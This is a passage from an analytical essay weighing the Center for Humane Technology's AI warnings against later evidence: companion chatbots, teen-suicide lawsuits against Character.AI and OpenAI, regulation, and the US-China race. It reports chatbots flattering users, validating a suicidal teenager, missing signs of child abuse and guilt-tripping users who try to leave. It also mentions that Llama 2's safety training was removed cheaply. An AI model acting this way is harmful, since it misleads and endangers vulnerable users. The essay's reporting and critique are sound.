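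That shift would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. It would not have changed the result in any state in 2024, when the closest state, Wisconsin, was decided by 0.9 points. With five times the reach, the lasting shift would be about 0.7 points, and the rival campaign would presumably have a chatbot too.

Voters are hard to reach. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of canvassing, calls and ads in general elections was zero. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same point about fakes, arguing that AI makes content cheaper to produce but does nothing to deliver it. The comparison with social media misled Harris and Raskin, because Facebook's ranking could affect so many people only because they were already looking at Facebook. Computing power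 does not give a campaign such an audience, and the bots in Raskin's forecast would first have had to find people willing to befriend them.

Voters have started to ask chatbots about elections. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source. Groups on the left and right now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them.

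If machine persuasion comes to decide elections, this is a likelier route than the one Raskin described, and it would give the power to the companies that run the chatbots. Harris's older argument that platforms, not advertisers, control what people see in their feeds suggests the same conclusion. So far the influence has been mixed. Ahmed reports that in the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots consistently pushed back when researchers presented them with conspiracy theories about elections.

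## AI companions and the race to intimacy

A chatbot can influence people only if they keep talking to it. In the March 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that companies would compete to keep people talking, in a "race to intimacy". Raskin said the winner would be the chatbot that had the "primary intimate relationship in your life". Harris's example was Replika, an app that offers people an AI friend, and he said nothing it did was illegal.

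The prediction applies the argument about autoplay to conversation. People have limited time for videos and probably even less room in their lives for confidants. A chatbot that remembers someone's worries is harder to leave than a newsfeed, because a rival chatbot would have none of that history. Each company therefore has a reason to make its chatbot warmer and more flattering than the others, whatever its staff think of the result.

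Some later products closely fit the description of a race to intimacy. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, an animated companion called Ani, with an affection score that rose as the user talked to her. That spring, Mark Zuckerberg had said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, and suggested that AI could supply some of them.

### The My AI test

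Raskin illustrated the danger with My AI, the chatbot that Snapchat had introduced ten days before the talk. It sat at the top of a user's chat list and answered at any hour. Posing as a 13-year-old, he wrote that he had met someone 18 years older on Snapchat who was taking him on a romantic trip out of state. My AI replied that this sounded like a lot of fun. When he asked about having sex for the first time, it told him to wait until he was ready and to practise safe sex, then gave tips on setting the mood. None of the replies he showed warned him or suggested telling an adult.

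Harris added that about 100 million of Snapchat's users were under 25. But Snap had so far offered My AI only to its roughly 2.5 million paying Snapchat+ subscribers.

Snap responded in April that My AI would now consider the age on a user's account, and that only 0.01 per cent of its replies had broken the company's rules. Snap's example of a common violation was My AI repeating a user's rude words, so its review could easily have passed the advice Raskin received. The same month, Snap began offering My AI free to everyone. By June more than 150 million people had sent it 10 billion messages, and at the rate Snap reported, about a million of the replies would have broken the rules.

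The test is better evidence for a race to recklessness than for a race to intimacy. My AI failed to recognise that a child was describing abuse, and a hastily released homework helper that was not designed to act as a friend might have failed in the same way.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing her, alleges in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that Sewell used the app compulsively, lost sleep and withdrew from people, that characters sent him romantic messages, and that the app's safeguards failed when he wrote about suicide. In written testimony to the Senate in September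 2025, Garcia said that for such companies "children's emotional dependence means market dominance" (Garcia, 2025).

She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had made a licensing deal with Character.AI in August 2024. Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, values the deal at about $2.7 billion. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Google's reply that the two companies were unrelated and that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models.

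On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as it protects other media. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. Tech Justice Law presents this as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. That goes too far, because she added the words "at this stage" and let the company invoke its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce, according to the Free Speech Center. She also dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported. FIRE, a free-speech group, called her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

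On 7 January 2026, before a jury had weighed Garcia's evidence, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026). The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

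By then Character.AI had changed its product. It first added a more restricted model for under-18s and notices after an hour's use, as ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a drastic step for a company with a mostly young audience.

The Raine family's suit concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using it for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*, 2025) and isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From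 Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

The family's law firm, Edelson, says that just before releasing its GPT-4o model in May 2024, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, in order to increase engagement. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats without the necessary context. In court, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the chats, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline while keeping the conversation going.

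The case has not reached trial. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine is among the coordinated cases, which have since grown to 19, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the trial judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

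The Center for Humane Technology helped the families' lawyers in both cases. It was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. Its staff researched Character.AI's design, taught the lawyers how the technology worked and helped develop the argument that a race to build AGI had led to the dangerous design, according to its *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI and Google. In the Raine case, it advised the lawyers on launching the case and worked on publicity, according to its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI. The lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), quotes the Center's policy director, Camille Carlton, as saying that companies are "racing to design products that monetize user attention and intimacy". Because the Center helped make the families' case, the lawsuits are not independent confirmation of the prediction.

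State governments have also begun to reuse the case against social media. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those the states had just settled with Meta.

*What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (Mondaq) calls the social-media trials an important preview but "not a perfect template". Section 230, which protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, should help a company less when its own software wrote the words. But *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a Florida court in October that ChatGPT cannot count as a product. If courts agree, families will lose the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, though they could still argue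 negligence.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Both families blame the way a chatbot agreed with a distressed teenager. Researchers use the word sycophancy for the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own good. It can develop without any plan to keep people hooked, because developers train chatbots using human ratings, and people tend to favor answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

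OpenAI provided the clearest example. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users soon posted responses in which ChatGPT praised bad and even dangerous ideas. Altman called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

On 2 May OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training uses several of these signals, which are scores that determine which kinds of answer a model learns to give. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

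Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, although nobody has told the model to flatter and the main signal still rates the honest answer higher.

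OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released the update because of their reaction and later called that the wrong decision. This closely resembles Harris's criticism of newsfeeds, which treat what people respond to in the moment as a measure of what is good for them. But OpenAI reversed course within days, without an order from any regulator. The update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks earlier. His parents' case concerns the earlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been offering for almost a year.

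### Attachment, loneliness and dependence

The evidence on companionship is more mixed than the lawsuits suggest. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. In one week-long experiment, the relief recurred each day.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants were assigned at random to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, practical or open-ended conversations. These assignments mattered much less than how long people chose to talk. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT,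 so it could not show whether using it for a month makes people lonelier.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the race to intimacy in randomised trials with 3,532 people, reported in late 2025. They altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but people showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not measurably improve. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is typical of a compulsive habit, so this result supports Harris and Raskin. But attachment was strongest when the model sought a relationship only moderately, which suggests that even a company seeking only to maximise attachment would stop well short of constant flattery.

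Serious attachment to ChatGPT seems to be rare, but it has so many users that the number affected is still large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which was 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users. Nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by Wisner Baum. Most of the teenagers who used them still spent more time with their friends than with AI companions.

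### The first rules for companion chatbots

California was among the first states to regulate these products. Its companion-chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required similar reminders and suicide procedures since November 2025.

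An earlier draft of the California law was much closer to Harris's argument. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the slot-machine principle he described in 2013, or from encouraging people to use them more. Lawmakers removed that clause. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, saying it might lead to a total ban for minors. The enacted law deals mostly with warnings and emergencies, and leaves companies free to compete for users' attachment.

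The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has so far mainly asked companies for information. In January 2025 it sent the Justice Department a complaint about the risks of Snap's My AI to young users, over the objection of commissioner Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson became chairman days later, and that September the commission ordered seven companies, including Snap, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

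### What chatbot makers compete for

The Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* says that intimate data feeds "business models that thrive on prolonged engagement". That describes advertising well but is only partly true of subscriptions. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent in computing. The company keeps $17 from someone who sends 300 messages a month and loses $10 on someone who sends 3,000. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it so much.

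Companies that sell subscriptions instead of advertising also benefit from attachment, because a person who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is less likely to cancel. Replika charged extra for a romantic partner. When it removed erotic conversation in February 2023, users protested, and within weeks it restored the feature for existing customers. The race to intimacy does not need advertising, but it needs customers who pay for companionship, and many pay for something else, such as help with code.

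OpenAI is hard to place because it sells to both groups and most of its users pay nothing. In August 2025 it said it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent. In November the New York Times reported that OpenAI had released the sycophantic April update after tests showed users were more likely to come back to it daily. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. This reporting is the strongest evidence that engagement influences the company's decisions.

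OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised not to optimise for time spent and to keep ads away from under-18s and from conversations about mental health. Meta has gone further. In most countries, it has used people's conversations with its AI since December 2025 to choose which ads and posts they see. Harris's old advice about mission statements applies here, because advertising will give OpenAI a reason it did not have in 2023 to break its promises.

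Competition discourages sycophancy where customers lose money on bad advice. A business that uses AI to review its software does not want faulty code praised. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude, and advertised the promise during the Super Bowl. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as less sycophantic, reporting that sycophantic replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

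But some consumers complained that GPT-5 lacked warmth and mourned relationships they felt they had lost, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days and made GPT-5 friendlier. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The pressure for warmth came from users in this case, so even a company with no rivals would have faced some of it.

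The prediction has been most accurate for apps that sell only companionship. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps and found that in more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the more manipulative farewells also made them more likely to say they would quit the app. One of the six apps, designed for mental well-being, used none of these tactics.

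## The social-media lesson in Washington, and the objection about China

States wrote the first American laws on companion chatbots. Senators of both parties have said since 2023 that they must not repeat their social-media mistake with AI, but Congress has passed very little legislation.

### Regrets at the Altman hearing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of current AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) put "social media regrets" first among the hearing's policy themes.

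The senators had different regrets about social media. Lindsey Graham blamed Section 230, which protects platforms from lawsuits. He gave the example of a mother who complains three times that bullies are using an app against her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Chris Coons complained that Congress had not even given researchers access to the platforms' algorithms. Alex Padilla said the companies had neglected moderation in languages other than English. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, came closest to Harris's argument, because he feared that AI trained on personal data would make the "war for attention" much worse.

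Altman told the senators it was "tempting to use the frame of social media" but that ChatGPT was different, since each person uses it alone and can check or change what it writes. He told Hawley that OpenAI had no advertising and would love people to use ChatGPT less, because the company was short of chips. That was a fair account of the company's incentives in 2023, but OpenAI began testing advertisements less than three years later.

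Some of the Center's material had reached the hearing. Marcus described a system that had told a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl how to hide a trip with a 31-year-old man from her parents. He named neither Snapchat nor Raskin, but the ages match Raskin's test of My AI two months earlier. The senators' regret about social media was older than this material. They were already worrying about engagement when Harris testified in 2019, and the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on online child abuse the week before Altman testified.

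The social-media precedent was a reason to act early, but a senator who regretted Section 230 could have supported any of the three proposals. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the one for medicines. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections.

### Llama 2 and the Insight Forum

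Joe Biden was also determined not to repeat earlier administrations' failure to regulate big technology companies, according to Platformer's *AI visits the White House*. Tristan Harris met Biden to discuss regulating AI, and talked about the meeting in NPR's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). In October 2023, Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

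Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. He invited more than 20 technology executives, union leaders and campaigners, including Harris and Raskin, to a private session on 13 September 2023. More than two-thirds of senators came. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, every guest raised a hand, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Harris found this hopeful. He also repeated the third rule from his March talk, telling Fox Business (*Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*) that a "race to release" would end badly unless something slowed it.

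Harris's best-known contribution that day concerned Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released two months earlier for anyone to download and modify. Senators were already uneasy about such open models. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) records that he and Blumenthal had written to Mark Zuckerberg in June about the leak of an earlier version. Harris told the forum that his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon.

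Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find the information on the internet. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, relaying a Politico story, reports that he found it with a simple Google search while the room laughed. But others who were there remembered Harris's claim as one of the few moments that caught the senators' attention, though the discussion soon moved on.

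Harris was right about the safety controls, and his figure was if anything too high. Researchers later removed Llama 2's safety training for less than $200, according to Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*. But he did not show that the instructions would have helped anyone. In a RAND Corporation exercise published in January 2024, teams planning a biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. Zuckerberg was therefore probably right about Llama 2, but his answer applied only to models that provide no more information than a search engine. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

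Social media is a poor guide to this danger. Meta can change Instagram for everyone overnight, and the states have forced it to change the app for teenagers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already copied to their own computers. The argument for caution before release is therefore stronger for open models than it was for newsfeeds, and Harris could have made it without mentioning newsfeeds.

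The show of hands did not lead to a law. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped run the forum, told the guests that how the government should regulate AI, "if at all", was still under debate, as Elkind (2023) reported in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*. The senators' road map, published in May 2024, recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left committees to write the rules. By then many in Congress had turned against licensing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, called it "the wrong path" in an interview quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

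Lobbying may explain part of the change. Clients hired 3,410 lobbyists on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The 2023 total counts a lobbyist once for each client and represents 2,136 individuals. The companies had watched the social-media hearings too, and they started lobbying much earlier this time.

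### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium feared that companies would have to obey dozens of conflicting rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,000 AI measures pending around the country. The Center published a statement in response on 16 May. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

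If Congress's failure to regulate social media changed any vote, it was probably Marsha Blackburn's. The Tennessee Republican had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, but abandoned it the day before the vote. She said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law, which social media's critics had wanted for years. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

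She had other reasons. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and at the 2023 hearing she had pressed Altman about songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Other opponents of the moratorium rarely needed the comparison with social media. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Encode AI, a youth advocacy group, warning of deepfake pornography and fraud against elderly people. Seventeen Republican governors objected to stripping states of the right to regulate, according to the committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

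The size of the majority is weak evidence of any of these motives. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators who cared about children, state powers or country music all cast the same vote, as did those who did not want to be on the losing side. The comparison probably influenced Blackburn, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the other 98.

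### A wide coalition and little federal law

Two weeks after the vote, the Center for Humane Technology joined 20 other organisations in endorsing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley. It would protect AI company employees from retaliation if they report dangers. The Center had spent much of 2023 calling for AI to be released more slowly, but this bill dealt with conduct inside the companies that outsiders cannot see.

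In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order meant to do part of what the moratorium would have done. According to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, the order directs agencies to identify "burdensome" state AI rules and withhold funding, such as money for rural broadband, from states that keep them. States and others have challenged it in court. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* argued that the order offered no national rules to replace the state laws and so would leave nobody accountable.

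*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Center is one of more than 40 organisations that signed it, and few other causes would bring them together. The signatories include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. They also include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which represent people who fear that humans will lose control of AI altogether.

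The social-media precedent helps explain why some of these groups signed. Parents RISE!, the Heat Initiative and Design It For Us campaigned for children's safety online before they turned to AI, and David's Legacy Foundation fights cyberbullying. But a union worried about its members' jobs or a church worried about human dignity has reason to sign such a statement regardless of Facebook's history. The breadth of the coalition shows that many groups want limits on AI, but not that they would agree on which ones.

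Lawmakers promised not to repeat their failure on social media, but according to Moore's statement, the United States had no comprehensive federal rules on developing or using AI as of June 2026. The main exception is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025 and which is largely a social-media law. The act criminalizes sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The companies' safety accord with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes that Congress has a history of getting stuck, on privacy, social media and now AI.

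### The objection and the 2023 reply

Many in Washington who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing it down, because they believe that China would keep going and an authoritarian government would then own the most powerful systems. Business leaders add that regulation alone could make the United States lose the race, a view that the Carnegie Endowment contrasted with warnings about an AI free-for-all at home. Harris's own argument strengthens the objection, because the prisoner's dilemma he described between companies also applies to countries.

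Harris and Raskin answered the objection about China in their talk of March 2023. They argued that unregulated release would weaken the United States, as they believed social media had. They said China's government considered chatbots unsafe because it could not control their output, and was keeping them from its own public. Chinese developers, they added, were following the Americans closely and learning from models that Americans published, so publishing less would slow them too, and American export controls on advanced chips were already holding China back. They concluded that American companies could release less, do research as fast as they liked, and keep their lead.

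Harari and colleagues carried the claim about national weakness into the New York Times, and Harris still uses it. "We beat China to social media," he told GZERO Media (2025), adding that this had made the United States "radically weaker". The evidence that social media divided Americans is mixed, and his comparison leaves out what the United States gained. Social media made Meta one of the richest companies in the world, and Meta now spends much of its advertising revenue on AI. A critic could reasonably answer that winning the social-media race helped pay for the AI race.

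The claim that China was holding back its chatbots was out of date within six months. In July 2023 China published rules requiring generative AI to respect socialist ideology, and on 31 August Baidu opened its chatbot to the public. But China has kept regulating AI. Companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft included requirements that companies remind users to pause after two hours and step in when users showed signs of addiction. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached.

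China has regulated chatbots more strictly than the United States and still caught up a good deal, which supports Harris by showing that a country with strict rules does not necessarily lose the race. But he had also suggested that China's fear of its own chatbots would keep it from competing, and it did not. Many of the Chinese rules also protect the Communist Party from criticism, so they are a poor model for an American law.

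Events first supported Harris's argument about open models, then made it outdated. The Chinese start-up 01.AI built its first model on Llama's design, and Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for their own use. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and let anyone download it. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and American start-ups were building on them. Chinese developers would therefore lose little if Meta stopped publishing its models.

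OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, even a closed model helps rivals once the public can use it, which is a better argument for slower release than the one about open models. But a company that holds back its best model from rivals also keeps it from paying customers.

Export controls are the hardest step to judge. Many people doubted that they worked after DeepSeek said it had built its model at a fraction of ChatGPT's cost, and Open to Debate soon held a debate on the question, *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) still puts the United States ahead in large models that can carry out tasks, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots.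 The controls have probably slowed China without stopping it. Harris was also relying on a policy that Washington could reverse. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### The case for winning

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have set out eight scenarios for competing with China. The first is the strongest case for hurrying. In a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Walter Isaacson summed up its three conditions as being that AI leads to AGI, that a country that gets there second finds it hard to catch up, and that China is racing to be first. A country that slows down could lose its position for good if all three hold, but could recover if any one of them fails.

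Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, made a related case in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The United States and its allies have a large advantage in making chips, he said, and the question is how long they can keep it before China learns to make its own. On this view, waiting uses up part of a temporary advantage. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) made a milder case to senators, saying that American leadership would bring the country some lasting benefit.

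The effect of a delay on America's lead depends on its length. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead. A six-month pause in training would leave them two months ahead if China kept going. Releasing each model six months later while research continued would preserve the eight-month lead, except for what the labs lost by forgoing revenue and lessons from users. The 2023 reply is therefore a much better defence of slower release than of a pause in training. But within weeks of the talk, Harris signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for such a pause, which the reply did little to defend.

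Sullivan's first scenario also has a weakness, because an AI powerful enough to give one country a permanent advantage may also be powerful enough to escape that country's control. Being first would then not protect the country. The people most convinced that AGI is close therefore have the most reason both to hurry and to fear hurrying.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who used to run the electronics company HTC's business in China, is a blunter critic. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Chinese regulation of chatbots gives him some support, but his claim is untested because no Chinese lab has held back a model to match an American delay. In another podcast from the same organisation, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian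 Mallaby argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. In his 2023 reply, Harris had promised that the first two did not conflict.

### From keeping the lead to making a deal

Harris has gradually changed his answer. In 2023 he said that the United States could slow its releases and stay ahead. By October 2025 he said that the lead was the wrong goal, and that countries were competing over "who's better at applying and governing" AI. That answers people who worry about weak schools and lonely teenagers, but not people who worry about cyberattacks and weapons, because a country that governs AI better could still lose to one with stronger weapons.

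In September 2026 he hoped for an agreement between the United States and China. He told TMZ in *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) that the two could come together on AI, and that other countries could force them to. Ten days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported. Biden and Xi had set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

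These arrangements provide for talks but do not limit what either country may build. They still count against the claim that China will never discuss restraint. A limit would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need to know whether the other was keeping to it. Governments could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are probably best placed to force others to accept limits, because they make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. So far they have mostly used that power to help the United States stay ahead.

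## The AI Doc and the evidence on public persuasion

To support his hope for an agreement with China, Harris points to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast in November 1983. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy some of their nuclear missiles. Harris and Raskin believe the film helped bring about the treaty, and have said since their 2023 talk that AI needs a film like it. Their best hope so far for such a film is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Harris told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that he hoped it would be "kind of like" *An Inconvenient Truth* or *The Social Dilemma* for AI.

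### The film and Harris's part in it

Daniel Roher, who made an Oscar-winning documentary about the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Roher appears on screen as a worried father-to-be who asks AI experts whether this is a good time to have a child. He first meets people who fear human extinction. When he panics, his wife sends him to look for hope, and he interviews enthusiasts. He then questions AI company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who give him little reassurance. He uses the word "apocaloptimist" for someone who expects both disaster and progress.

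Harris and Raskin influenced the film from the start. Its producer Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, took up the subject after watching *The Social Dilemma* and hearing Harris's warnings, according to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Kwan recalls that Harris and Raskin contacted him soon after ChatGPT came out. He then sent their 2023 talk to Ted Tremper, a television producer who joined the project, and told him that the race to the bottom of the brain stem would become a race to intimacy.

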